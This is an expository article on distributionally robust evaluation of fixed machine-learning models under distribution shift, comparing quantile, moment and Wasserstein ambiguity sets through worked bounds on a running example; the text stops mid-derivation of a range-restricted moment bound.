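# Quantile, Moment and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Evaluating Models under Distribution Shift

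## Testing a fixed model against a set of possible distributions

Distributionally robust evaluation bounds how much worse a trained machine-learning model could do on data that differ from its test data. The evaluator keeps the model fixed, specifies a set of probability distributions that future data might follow, called the ambiguity set, and looks for the distribution under which the model does worst. The evaluator can define this set by quantiles of the inputs (the value below which, say, 95% of cases fall), by moments such as the mean and variance, or by a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The choice affects how high the bound is, how hard it is to compute, and whether people outside statistics can judge if it is reasonable.

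### Why a test average does not carry over

The usual test averages the model's errors on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training. Cross-validation (which rotates the held-out portion) and the bootstrap (which resamples the data to estimate the margin of error) refine that average. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) points out that both methods still assume the test and training data come from one distribution, so they miss differences between training and deployment. A larger test set reduces the sampling error but doesn't show how the model would perform at a different hospital or with different customers.

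Suppose a model errs on 2% of common cases and on 40% of a rare kind that makes up 1% of the test data. Its test error is about 2.4%. If that kind makes up 30% of cases at deployment, the same model's error is 13.4%.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, list documented drops of this sort in speech recognition, automated essay scoring and wildlife monitoring. They add that state-of-the-art language and vision models lose accuracy even on new data built by a near-identical process. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a model's tumour classification on 20 batches of data from two new sites and found that it performed worse there than at its original site.

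Other ways to find out how a model performs under distribution shift have limitations. Developers can collect more datasets, but this is expensive and sometimes impossible. Subbaswamy and colleagues note, for example, that nobody can ethically force loan applicants to change their spending to test a credit model. Developers can also monitor the model in use, but this requires labels for recent predictions, which in many fields arrive late or not at all, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes. If the deployment site is known, a statistician can try to estimate the loss there directly. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) did this for hospitals whose patients differed and whose records included outcomes for only some patients. Correcting for only one of these two problems could give a misleading estimate. A worst-case bound requires less knowledge of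 the deployment site, but it may be too pessimistic.

### Loss, quantiles, moments and a running example

Write $f$ for the fixed model, $X$ for its input, $Y$ for the true label and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that says how bad a prediction is. The expected loss under a distribution $P$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

the long-run average loss if cases keep arriving from $P$. The nominal distribution $P_0$ is the distribution of the available test data, and the test average is an estimate of the expected loss under $P_0$ alone.

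For a single numerical input, the distribution function $F(t)=P(X\le t)$ gives the share of cases at or below $t$. The quantile function runs the other way:

$$Q(a)=\inf\{t: F(t)\ge a\},\qquad 0<a<1.$$

$Q(a)$ is the smallest value that has at least a share $a$ of the cases at or below it, so $Q(0.5)$ is the median. The definition uses an infimum because $F$ can have jumps and flat stretches, as it always does for a finite dataset. The $k$-th moment is $\mathbb{E}[X^k]$. The first moment is the mean, and the variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean.

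Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models*, build shifts from quantiles partly because quantiles always exist, while moments may not. For example, Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, study a demand distribution with a finite mean but an infinite second moment. If the input has a bounded range, all its moments are finite.

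The running example has such a range. One input $X$ lies between 0 and 10, and its nominal distribution is uniform, so $F(t)=t/10$ and $Q(a)=10a$. The median and the mean are both 5, the 95% quantile is 9.5, and the variance is $25/3$, or about 8.33. Three losses go with it:

| Loss | Value at input $x$ | Nominal expectation | Largest value on the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ itself | $x$ | 5 | 10 |
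| The event that $X$ is at least 9.5 | 1 if $x\ge 9.5$, otherwise 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| The excess of $X$ over 8 | $\max(x-8,\,0)$ | 0.2 | 2 |

The first loss represents a model whose error grows steadily with the input. The second represents a model that works up to a threshold and then fails completely, and the third represents one that has no loss up to 8 and gets steadily worse beyond it. Integrating each loss against the uniform density of $1/10$ gives its nominal expectation. For the third loss, the excess over 8, this is $\int_8^{10}(x-8)/10\,dx=0.2$.

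The same shift can affect them very differently. If every case between 9 and 9.5 moves up to 9.5, the probability of the event doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, while the other two expectations rise by only 0.0125. Any set that allows this small shift must therefore allow the expected value of the second loss to double, even if it allows the other two to change very little.

All three losses depend only on the input, whereas a real loss also depends on the label. The example still applies if $\ell(x)$ is the average loss among cases with input $x$ and this average stays the same when the input distribution shifts, a situation called covariate shift. A bound over input distributions does not cover changes in the relation between input and label, such as a disease starting to present differently.

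### The ambiguity set and the worst-case risk

Given an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, the worst-case risk is the largest expected loss of the fixed model over that set:

$$R(\mathcal{P})=\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

It is a supremum and not a maximum because in some sets the expected loss can approach the limit without reaching it.

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the two extremes for an ambiguity set. If the set contains a single known distribution, the worst-case risk is an ordinary expectation. If it contains every distribution on the range of possible inputs, the worst-case distribution can put all the probability on the single worst input. In the running example that input is 10, which gives the last column of the table. Every ambiguity set on this range that includes the nominal distribution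 therefore gives a worst-case risk between 5 and 10 for the first loss, between 0.05 and 1 for the second, and between 0.2 and 2 for the third. The choice of set determines where the risk falls between these limits.

A quantile set contains all distributions whose quantiles at chosen levels equal given values or lie in given intervals, such as a median of 5 and a 95% quantile between 9 and 9.8. A moment set contains all distributions with given or bounded means, variances, covariances or higher moments. A Wasserstein ball contains all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance, the radius, of the nominal distribution. This distance depends on how much probability mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

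The Wasserstein ball needs a full nominal distribution as its centre and shrinks to that distribution as the radius falls to zero. Quantile and moment sets need only a few numbers, which could come from a census table or an expert. But even when those numbers are exact, the set nearly always contains many distributions, because very different distributions can share the same few quantiles or the same mean and variance.

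The evaluator also has to choose the size of the set. One way to avoid this choice is to fix the largest tolerable loss and find the smallest shift that makes the model's loss exceed it, as *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) does. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) considers such measures more intuitive because engineers can more easily specify a tolerable error than the size of a set of distributions.

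### From an inventory problem to trained models

The mathematics is much older than its use in assessing existing models. In *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), Herbert Scarf considered a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand and who knows only its mean and variance. Scarf found the order with the best expected profit under the least favourable demand distribution. The calculation depends on the expected excess of demand over the order, which is the third loss of the running example with the order in place of 8, and the least favourable distribution puts all its probability on just two values. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) reports that early research dealt mainly with moment sets. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye, whose 2010 paper studied sets with uncertain means and covariances, coined the name "distributionally robust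 optimization". Because moment sets admit implausible distributions that ample data could rule out, researchers in the 2010s turned to sets of distributions close to the observed data. Some measured closeness by divergences, which compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes, and others by transport cost. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) made sets based on transport cost practical for many losses. As late as 2021, Subbaswamy and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, accurate estimation of the worst-case risk had received little attention, although many papers had trained models against it.

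The difference between the two tasks is one operation. Distributionally robust optimization chooses the model parameters $\theta$ as well as the worst distribution:

$$\inf_{\theta}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)].$$

Evaluation keeps $\theta$ fixed and solves only the inner problem, which Kuhn and colleagues call "nature's subproblem". *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) likewise describes its aim as worst-case evaluation of a fixed model and "not optimization". Its method uses the losses recorded on the original data and does not need the model itself.

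Dropping the outer problem saves a great deal of computation. In the experiments of *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), training a robust network took 75,000 updates, each involving worst-case expectations. Li and colleagues point to an earlier training method for their kind of set that must solve a convex program with $n^2$ variables at every gradient step, where $n$ is the number of data points. An evaluator solves the inner problem only once per model and set, and so can use sets that would be impractical in training.

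Evaluation also depends more than decision-making on whether the worst-case distribution is realistic. Critics have long complained that Scarf's two-point distribution is not. Das and colleagues reasonably reply that only the order quantity matters in practice. Scarf's order is also optimal for a particular heavy-tailed demand distribution, and over a wide range of costs and prices it is very close to the best order for roughly normal demand. An unrealistic worst case can therefore still lead to a sensible decision. In evaluation, however, the worst-case risk is itself the result. If the distribution behind it could never occur, the reported figure doesn't describe anything that could happen to the model.

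### Tightness, tractability and interpretability

According to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, an ambiguity set should be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, small enough to exclude pathological distributions, easy to set from data, and convenient for computation. These demands conflict, and much of the disagreement over which set to use is about which demand to give up.

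A bound is tight if some distribution in the set attains or approaches it. For example, Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of $\mu/\tau$ on the probability that a non-negative quantity with mean $\mu$ reaches a level $\tau\ge\mu$, and a distribution with probability $\mu/\tau$ at $\tau$ and the rest at 0 attains this bound. Tightness depends only on the bound and the set, so it guarantees nothing about the world. In the running example, the bound of 10 on the first loss is useless even though it is tight over all distributions on the range. A low bound also gives no assurance if the deployment distribution lies outside the set. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* cites studies in which models that withstood changes in the mix of cases were still vulnerable to corrupted inputs, so a reassuring result for one kind of shift need not extend to another.

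The worst-case risk is tractable if a computer can find it, or a good upper bound on it, in reasonable time. Tractability isn't guaranteed, because the search runs over whole distributions and so has infinitely many unknowns. The standard remedy is duality, which replaces the problem with one that has few unknowns but a constraint at every possible input. How hard the new problem is depends on both the loss and the set. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a closed formula for the worst case over a histogram set, which is similar to the quantile set but constrains the probabilities of intervals. The worst case over its moment set requires maximizing over all possible inputs. For Wasserstein balls, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive linear programs for several classes of loss, which include all three losses in the running example. The loss of a deep network,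 as a function of its input, rarely has such a convenient form.

Interpretability is harder to define and has two sides. One is whether people who know the field can understand the set well enough to object to it. Il Idrissi and colleagues imagine economists who expect the median wage to drop from 2,000 to 1,800 dollars and want to know whether a forecasting model would still work. That figure is easier to dispute than a transport budget of 0.3 in some mixture of rescaled units. Li and colleagues make the more general complaint that earlier robust methods used shifts "modeled after mathematical convenience", which were often hard to interpret and often produced models that were too conservative.

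The worst distribution in the set should also be plausible. Thams and colleagues consider a model that diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. A set that places no limit on how testing habits may change is easy to describe, but its worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which no real hospital does. Attempts to exclude such cases can make the set too narrow. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) criticizes divergence-based sets for admitting only values already present in the nominal data. It also criticizes the relaxed versions of Wasserstein sets, adopted to ease computation, for admitting many distributions inconsistent with those data.

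## Sets defined by quantiles

A quantile set for one input fixes the share of cases at or below a few chosen values and leaves the rest of the distribution open. In the running example, an evaluator might accept that half of future cases will be at or below 5 and nine tenths at or below 9, then ask how badly the model could do under any distribution with those two shares. With a single input, this worst case is a sum of three terms.

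### The exact definition

Writing "the median is $b$" as $Q(0.5)=b$ can exclude the dataset from which $b$ was computed. Suppose a test set has the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. Any number from 2 to 3 splits it in half. The quantile function returns the smallest of these, 2, but most software reports 2.5. Requiring $Q(0.5)=2.5$ would therefore exclude the test set itself.

Il Idrissi and colleagues consider it somewhat arbitrary to constrain only the smallest quantile. They count $b$ as an $\alpha$-quantile of $P$ whenever

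$$P(X<b)\ \le\ \alpha\ \le\ P(X\le b).$$

For levels $\alpha_1<\dots<\alpha_K$ and values $b_1<\dots<b_K$, the quantile set is then

$$\mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{quant}}=\{P:\ P(X<b_k)\le\alpha_k\le P(X\le b_k),\quad k=1,\dots,K\}.$$

If the distribution assigns no probability to the point $b_k$, the two inequalities reduce to $F(b_k)=\alpha_k$. Il Idrissi and colleagues show that the set contains at least one distribution whenever the levels and the values both strictly increase.

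Their definition also permits the levels 0 and 1, so the endpoints of the input's range can be treated as two more quantiles. In a model of river levels, for instance, they widen the range of a riverbed-roughness coefficient from 20–50 to 5–65. In the running example, the input ranges from 0 to 10, so $\alpha_0=0$, $b_0=0$, $\alpha_{K+1}=1$ and $b_{K+1}=10$.

### From quantiles to interval masses

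Two neighbouring quantiles determine how much probability lies between them. Rank the cases by their input. Those ranked between the shares $\alpha_{k-1}$ and $\alpha_k$ cannot lie below $b_{k-1}$ or above $b_k$. So $K$ quantiles cut the range into $K+1$ intervals,

$$I_k=[b_{k-1},b_k]\quad\text{with mass}\quad p_k=\alpha_k-\alpha_{k-1},\qquad k=1,\dots,K+1.$$

The set contains exactly the distributions that place mass $p_k$ on each interval $I_k$, however that mass is spread within the interval. Neighbouring intervals share an endpoint, and probability at that endpoint can count towards either interval. With a median of 5 and a 90% quantile of 9, the masses are 0.5 on $[0,5]$, 0.4 on $[5,9]$ and 0.1 on $[9,10]$.

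The probability of an interval is the expectation of its indicator function, which equals 1 inside the interval and 0 outside, so each quantile constraint is a constraint on an expectation. Kuhn and colleagues' definition of moment sets lets the evaluator constrain the expectation of any measurable function of the input, so a quantile set is formally a moment set. An indicator is flat except where it jumps, whereas the functions behind means and variances keep growing with the input. This difference changes the worst cases, so the separate name is still useful.

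*A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) treats a more general version, in which the range splits into regions of any kind, such as age groups or districts, each with a known probability. The set may also constrain other expectations.

Finding the worst case is a linear program, because the expected loss and the constraints are both linear in the probabilities. It has one unknown for each possible input. (Probability at a shared endpoint again counts towards whichever interval the evaluator assigns it to.) The dual program has only $K+1$:

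$$\min_{s_1,\dots,s_{K+1}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K+1}p_k s_k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad s_k\ge \ell(x)\ \text{ for all }x\in I_k.$$

The solution is the cheapest staircase that nowhere dips below the loss curve, where each step costs its height times the mass of its interval. The constraints don't link the steps to each other, so each one can come down until it touches the largest loss in its interval. That gives the closed form

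$$R(\mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{quant}})=\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}p_k M_k,\qquad M_k=\sup_{x\in I_k}\ell(x).$$

This result also follows without duality. The average loss within an interval can't exceed the largest loss there, so no distribution in the set has an expected loss above the sum. The bound is tight because a distribution can put each interval's whole mass at the point where the loss is largest, or where it is arbitrarily close to its supremum if the loss doesn't reach it. If the evaluator knows only the range, there is one interval with mass 1, and the formula gives the largest possible loss.

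The formula is simple because the set constrains only interval masses. Bertsimas, Brugman and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with General Uncertainty Structure*, also let an evaluator fix some linear moments, such as the mean. They describe the regions as nested, here $[0,5]$ inside $[0,9]$ inside $[0,10]$. An earlier framework required each region to lie strictly inside the next, which excludes these three because they share the endpoint 0. The new framework permits shared boundaries, which they note are common with one-sided quantile constraints. Their dual still has one constraint per region, but each constraint now compares the loss with a sloping line instead of a flat step. The slope is the same in every region, so the evaluator has to solve for the steps jointly.

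### The running example with two quantiles

The three losses of the running example have these worst-case risks when the median is 5 and the 90% quantile is 9:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{the input itself:}\quad & 0.5\times5+0.4\times9+0.1\times10=7.1\\
\text{the event }X\ge9.5:\quad & 0.5\times0+0.4\times0+0.1\times1=0.10\\
\text{the excess over 8:}\quad & 0.5\times0+0.4\times1+0.1\times2=0.60
\end{aligned}$$

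The nominal expectations are 5, 0.05 and 0.2. A single distribution attains all three bounds, with probability 0.5 at 5, 0.4 at 9 and 0.1 at 10. It does so because none of the losses ever decreases, which makes the right-hand end of each interval one of its worst points. For a loss that peaked at 7, the worst case would put the 0.4 probability at 7 instead of 9.

The bound of 7.1 on the mean is loose because the set allows the whole lower half of the cases to lie at 5. It also allows them to lie at 0. For example, the set contains a distribution with masses of 0.5 at 0, 0.4 at 5 and 0.1 at 9, whose mean is 2.9, because two quantiles only loosely constrain where cases lie between them.

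The tightness of the worst-case bound depends heavily on where the quantiles lie relative to the loss. Suppose the model fails whenever the input reaches some threshold $\tau$. With quantiles at 5 and 9, the worst-case failure probability is 1 for $\tau \le 5$, 0.5 for $5 < \tau \le 9$, and 0.10 for $\tau > 9$. The bound of 0.5 is almost exact at $\tau=5.1$, where the nominal probability is 0.49, but far above the nominal probability of 0.11 at $\tau=8.9$.

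An evaluator who knows where the model starts to fail should therefore fix a quantile just below that point. Fixing the 94% quantile at 9.4, for example, lowers the bound from 0.10 to 0.06. If the 95% quantile is fixed at 9.5 instead, the bound stays at 0.10, because the mass of 0.05 between 9 and 9.5 may all sit at 9.5, where the model already fails.

Adding quantiles throughout the range tightens the bound for any nondecreasing loss. If the quantiles divide the cases into $m$ groups of equal mass, the gap between the highest and lowest expected loss in the set is the total rise in the loss divided by $m$. With all nine deciles of the uniform distribution fixed, the mean must lie between 4.5 and 5.5, and the bound on the excess over 8 falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The bound on the event stays at 0.10, because 9 is still the nearest quantile below 9.5.

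Restricting the shape of the distribution also tightens the bound. The worst case over a quantile set needs at most $K+1$ points, and few real inputs are so concentrated. Kuhn and colleagues criticise moment sets in general for the same reason and recommend admitting only unimodal distributions, whose density has a single peak. Xu, Zheng and Jiang, in *A Robust Data-Driven Approach for Newsvendor Problem with Non-parametric Information*, divide the range of possible demand into parts and restrict the shape in each using what is known about the density there. If a part has known mass and a density that never falls as demand rises, the worst case for a seller who loses from low demand is an even spread over that part.

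Likewise, if the loss never decreases with the input and the density never rises within an interval, the worst case again spreads the probability evenly across that interval. In the running example, the worst-case distribution becomes uniform again, and the three bounds drop to 5, 0.05 and 0.2. The two quantiles are the same as before, so the entire improvement comes from the shape assumption. That assumption can fail in ordinary data, for example when cases cluster just below 9 because a form caps its entries at 9.

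### Inputs without an upper limit

Without the upper limit of 10, the last interval is $[9,\infty)$ and its mass of 0.1 can lie arbitrarily far out, so the bounds on the mean and on the excess over 8 become infinite. Fixing a higher quantile doesn't prevent this, because even a mass of 0.001 beyond the 99.9% quantile can make the expected value arbitrarily large. The bound on the event stays at 0.10 because its loss never exceeds 1. Bounds on an error rate, or on any other loss with a ceiling, also stay finite.

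If the loss is unbounded, the evaluator has to limit the tail, and the obvious way is to assert a range. In *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a guide for risk analysts, Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) argue that every variable in a real risk analysis is bounded, and call infinite means and variances a "mathematical bugaboo". They may be right, but that doesn't tell the evaluator which limit to choose, and the worst-case mean rises linearly with the limit. In the running example, raising the upper limit from 10 to 100 would raise the worst-case mean from 7.1 to 16.1. The largest value in the test data is a poor choice of limit because, as Ferson and colleagues warn, an input may be able to go far beyond anything yet recorded.

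Limiting the average in the tail is less drastic. The expected shortfall at the 90% level is the mean of the worst tenth of cases. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies sets that keep the expected shortfall between two limits. The lower limit excludes tails too mild for a stress test, and the upper limit excludes implausibly severe ones. If the evaluator removes the limit of 10 but requires the mean input of the top tenth to be at most 12, the worst-case mean is $0.5\times5+0.4\times9+0.1\times12=7.3$, and the bound on the excess over 8 is 0.80. The limit on the tail has to match how fast the loss grows. A squared loss would still have an infinite bound here, because a tiny part of the top tenth could move very far out while the average stayed at 12.

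Gao and colleagues focus on how to combine constraints of this kind while keeping the problem computationally manageable. A problem is much easier to solve if its set is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two members is also a member. Averaging two distributions' quantile functions gives a different result from averaging their distribution functions. Limits on expected shortfall and on one-dimensional Wasserstein distance are convex in quantile functions, while a constraint that fixes the variance is generally convex only in distribution functions. Gao and colleagues recommend choosing whichever form keeps the whole set convex. A constraint that fixes a quantile is convex in both forms, so it can be combined with either group.

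### Bands in level and bands in value

Evaluators usually don't know future quantiles exactly, but they can loosen the constraints in two ways. A level band keeps the values 5 and 9 fixed but lets the share of cases below each of them change by up to $\eta$. This suits uncertainty about the mix of cases, such as how many patients will be over 65. A value band keeps the levels 50% and 90% fixed but lets each quantile move by up to $\delta$, which is useful when the measurements are uncertain because prices may rise or a sensor may drift.

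Under a level band, mass can cross from one interval to its neighbour. Each boundary lets an amount $\eta$ cross in whichever direction raises the expected loss, so the worst-case risk becomes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}p_kM_k+\eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}|M_{k+1}-M_k|.$$

This holds as long as the bands around neighbouring levels do not overlap and stay between 0 and 1. If they overlap, the best crossings depend on each other and the evaluator must solve a small linear program with $K$ unknowns. The absolute values matter when the loss is not monotone. For example, if the model fails only for inputs between 6 and 8, the exact quantiles give a bound of 0.4, and $\eta=0.05$ raises it to 0.5 because mass can enter the middle interval from both sides.

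Under a value band, each mass $p_k$ keeps its size but can lie anywhere from $b_{k-1}-\delta$ to $b_k+\delta$, except that the ends of the range stay fixed. The worst-case risk is the sum of each mass times the largest loss in its widened interval. This sum is exact even though the widened intervals overlap, because however the masses spread over them, some $\alpha_k$-quantile of the resulting distribution still lies within $\delta$ of $b_k$. Ferson and colleagues use the same construction for a median known only within an interval. They assign half the probability to the interval from the minimum to the upper end of the median's interval, and the other half to the interval from its lower end to the maximum.

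The two bands give quite different results in the running example:

| Loss | Nominal expectation | Exact quantiles 5 and 9 | Levels may change by 0.05 | Values may move by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 5 | 7.1 | 7.35 | 7.55 |
| The event that the input is at least 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| The excess over 8 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The bound jumps to 0.50 because the 90% quantile can now reach 9.5, and the whole middle mass of 0.4 can move there too. If the quantiles could move by only 0.49, the bound would still be 0.10. Value bands can therefore give erratic results for a model that fails abruptly at a threshold, whereas the level band raises the bound by exactly $\eta$. For a loss without jumps, the value band adds at most $\delta$ times the steepest slope of the loss to the bound.

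Both bands can also surround a complete nominal distribution instead of a few points on it. The level band then requires $|F(t)-F_0(t)|\le\eta$ at every value $t$, where $F_0$ is the nominal distribution function, and the value band requires $|Q(a)-Q_0(a)|\le\delta$ at every level $a$, where $Q_0$ is the nominal quantile function. For the uniform distribution on 0 to 10, a level band of 0.05 and a value band of 0.5 contain the same distributions. The worst of them shifts every case up by 0.5, to a maximum of 10, which gives bounds of about 5.49, 0.10 and 0.30. The bounds on the mean and the excess are much lower than those in the table because cases can no longer gather at a few points.

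The two bands differ where the nominal density varies, most of all in a thin tail. Suppose the top 1% of cases are spread evenly between 50 and 100. A change of half a percentage point in level can move the 99.5% quantile from 75 to 100, while a value band of 0.5 would keep it between 74.5 and 75.5. If the input has no upper limit, the level band allows a mass of $\eta$ to be moved arbitrarily far out, which makes the worst-case mean infinite, whereas the value band allows the mean to rise by at most $\delta$.

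Each of these bands is related to a standard distance between distributions. In one dimension, the value band is a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, this distance depends only on the farthest that any probability moves, however little of it moves that far. The level band is related to the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. A level band limits only the probabilities of events of the form "the input is at most $t$", so it contains every distribution within the same total variation distance and many others. For example, changing every value in a dataset in the third decimal place can produce a total variation distance of 1 while barely altering the share of cases below any given value.

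### Robust priors and probability boxes

Bayesian statisticians worked with quantile sets decades before anyone used them to test machine-learning models. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the data arrive. An expert can often give a few quantiles of this distribution but seldom its whole shape. Il Idrissi and colleagues note that Bayesians have long regarded quantiles as one of the best formal ways to include expert knowledge. Robust Bayesian analysis considers every prior that has the stated quantiles and reports the range of resulting conclusions.

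The calculation resembles the worst-case risk but involves a ratio, because updating on data divides by the total probability of the data. Let $L(\theta)$ be the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the unknown quantity equals $\theta$, and let $A$ be a union of some of the intervals. The largest posterior probability of $A$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{I_k\subseteq A}p_k\,\sup_{I_k}L}{\sum_{I_k\subseteq A}p_k\,\sup_{I_k}L+\sum_{I_k\not\subseteq A}p_k\,\inf_{I_k}L}.$$

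The posterior probability of $A$ is highest when the prior puts its mass inside $A$ where the likelihood is highest, and its mass outside $A$ where the likelihood is lowest. With two intervals of mass 0.5 and a likelihood that ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 within each, the posterior probability of either interval can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Such wide ranges led to the same remedy as in the demand problem, which was to restrict the shape of the distribution. Anthony O'Hagan and James Berger studied priors with given quantiles and a single peak, but the exact calculations proved difficult. In 1988 they turned to a similar but much easier class to analyse, which they called quasiunimodal.

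Engineers arrived at quantile sets through the probability box. A probability box, or p-box, sets a lower and an upper limit on the distribution function at every value, and contains all distributions that stay within those limits. Fixing quantiles produces a box whose limits are step functions that meet at the fixed points, and this box contains exactly the distributions in the quantile set. By contrast, Ferson and colleagues point out that even the tightest box for a known range and mean contains distributions with the wrong mean.

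When the loss never decreases, the worst case is the distribution along the box's right-hand edge, which in the running example has masses at 5, 9 and 10. For other losses, the edges are not enough to find the worst case, and converting information into a box can discard details that affect it. Ferson and colleagues give two ways to place probability between 1 and 4. The first assigns 0.5 to $[1,3]$ and 0.5 to $[2,4]$, and the second assigns 0.5 to $[1,4]$ and 0.5 to $[2,3]$. Both lead to the same p-box, and both allow a mean of up to 3.5. However, a model that fails below 2 and above 3 could fail on every case under the first assignment but on at most half under the second, because it does not fail on $[2,3]$. An evaluator who kept only the box would report a worst-case failure rate of 1 for both.

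## Sets defined by means, variances and other moments

A mean and a variance limit how much probability can lie far from the mean, even if the input has no upper limit. Unlike a quantile, they don't fix the share of cases below any particular value. In the running example, the mean of 5 and the variance of 25/3 fix the expected value of the first loss, but they allow the second loss, the event that the input is at least 9.5, to be almost six times as likely as under the nominal distribution.

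### Exact and bounded moments

The simplest moment set fixes only the mean. A more common one also fixes the variance $\sigma^2$, or equivalently the second moment:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\mathrm{mom}}=\{P:\ \mathbb{E}_P[X]=\mu,\quad \mathbb{E}_P[X^2]=\mu^2+\sigma^2\}.$$

The evaluator can also restrict the input to a range. With several inputs, $\mu$ becomes a vector of means and a covariance matrix replaces the variance. This matrix contains the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two inputs rise and fall together.

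Evaluators rarely know future moments exactly. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) points out that a set with a fixed mean and covariance allows for an unknown shape but not for errors in the mean and covariance themselves. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, therefore bound the moments instead of fixing them. For one input with estimated mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$, their two conditions are

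$$(\mathbb{E}_P[X]-\hat\mu)^2\le\gamma_1\hat\sigma^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}_P[(X-\hat\mu)^2]\le\gamma_2\hat\sigma^2.$$

The first condition lets the mean move by up to $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ standard deviations. The second limits the average squared distance from the estimated mean, so any movement of the mean reduces the spread allowed around it. Neither condition sets a minimum spread, so the set includes the distribution with every case at $\hat\mu$.

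Kuhn and colleagues report that, given enough independent samples, one can choose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ so that the set contains the distribution that generated the data with any desired confidence. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so the evaluator needs wider limits if the deployment distribution differs from the one that produced the test data.

### The cheapest quadratic above the loss

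For a quantile set, the dual problem looks for the cheapest staircase above the loss curve. With a known mean and variance, it looks for the cheapest quadratic. Suppose that $q(x)=\lambda_0+\lambda_1x+\lambda_2x^2$ is at least as large as the loss at every possible input. Then every distribution in the set satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(X)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P[q(X)]\ =\ \lambda_0+\lambda_1\mu+\lambda_2(\mu^2+\sigma^2).$$

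The right-hand side involves only the two known moments, so it is the same number for the whole set. Each such quadratic therefore gives a valid upper bound, and the dual problem finds the lowest one:

$$\min_{\lambda_0,\lambda_1,\lambda_2}\ \lambda_0+\lambda_1\mu+\lambda_2(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lambda_0+\lambda_1x+\lambda_2x^2\ge\ell(x)\ \text{ for all possible }x.$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove that this minimum equals the worst-case risk as long as the moments are not at the very edge of what the range permits. On the range 0 to 10, a mean of 5 and a variance of 25 are at that edge, because the only distribution with those moments has half its probability at each end.

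The equality also shows how to find the worst distribution. A distribution that attains the bound must put all its probability on points where the quadratic touches the loss, because any probability where the quadratic is strictly above the loss would bring the expected loss below the bound. To solve a simple case by hand, one can find a quadratic that touches the loss at two points and check that some distribution on those points has the required mean and variance.

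The first loss is a straight line, so the quadratic can equal it everywhere and the worst-case mean is exactly 5. The quadratic can also equal any loss that is a quadratic function of the input, and the expected value of such a loss depends only on the input's mean and variance.

### Cantelli's bound and Scarf's bound in the running example

For the event that the input is at least 9.5, a suitable quadratic has to be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 from 9.5 upwards. Any parabola of the form

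$$q(x)=\left(\frac{x-c}{9.5-c}\right)^2,\qquad c<9.5,$$

meets both requirements. Its expectation is $(\sigma^2+(5-c)^2)/(9.5-c)^2$, which is lowest at $c=5-\sigma^2/4.5\approx3.15$. Substituting this value gives Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality:

$$P(X\ge\tau)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\tau-\mu)^2},\qquad \tau>\mu.$$

With $\tau=9.5$ the bound is $8.33/(8.33+20.25)\approx0.29$. The parabola touches the loss at 3.15 and at 9.5. A distribution with probability 0.71 at 3.15 and 0.29 at 9.5 has mean 5 and variance 25/3, so the bound is tight. Both points lie between 0 and 10, so restricting the input to that range does not change the bound.

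It does make a difference to the excess over 8. Without a range, the answer is Scarf's bound for a threshold $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\max(X-a,0)]\ \le\ \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{(a-\mu)^2+\sigma^2}-(a-\mu)\right).$$

For $a=8$ this gives 0.58. The worst distribution has probability 0.86 at 3.84 and 0.14 at 12.16, and no input in the example can reach 12.16. With the upper limit of 10 in place, the quadratic no longer has to stay above the loss beyond that limit, so a flatter and cheaper one will do:

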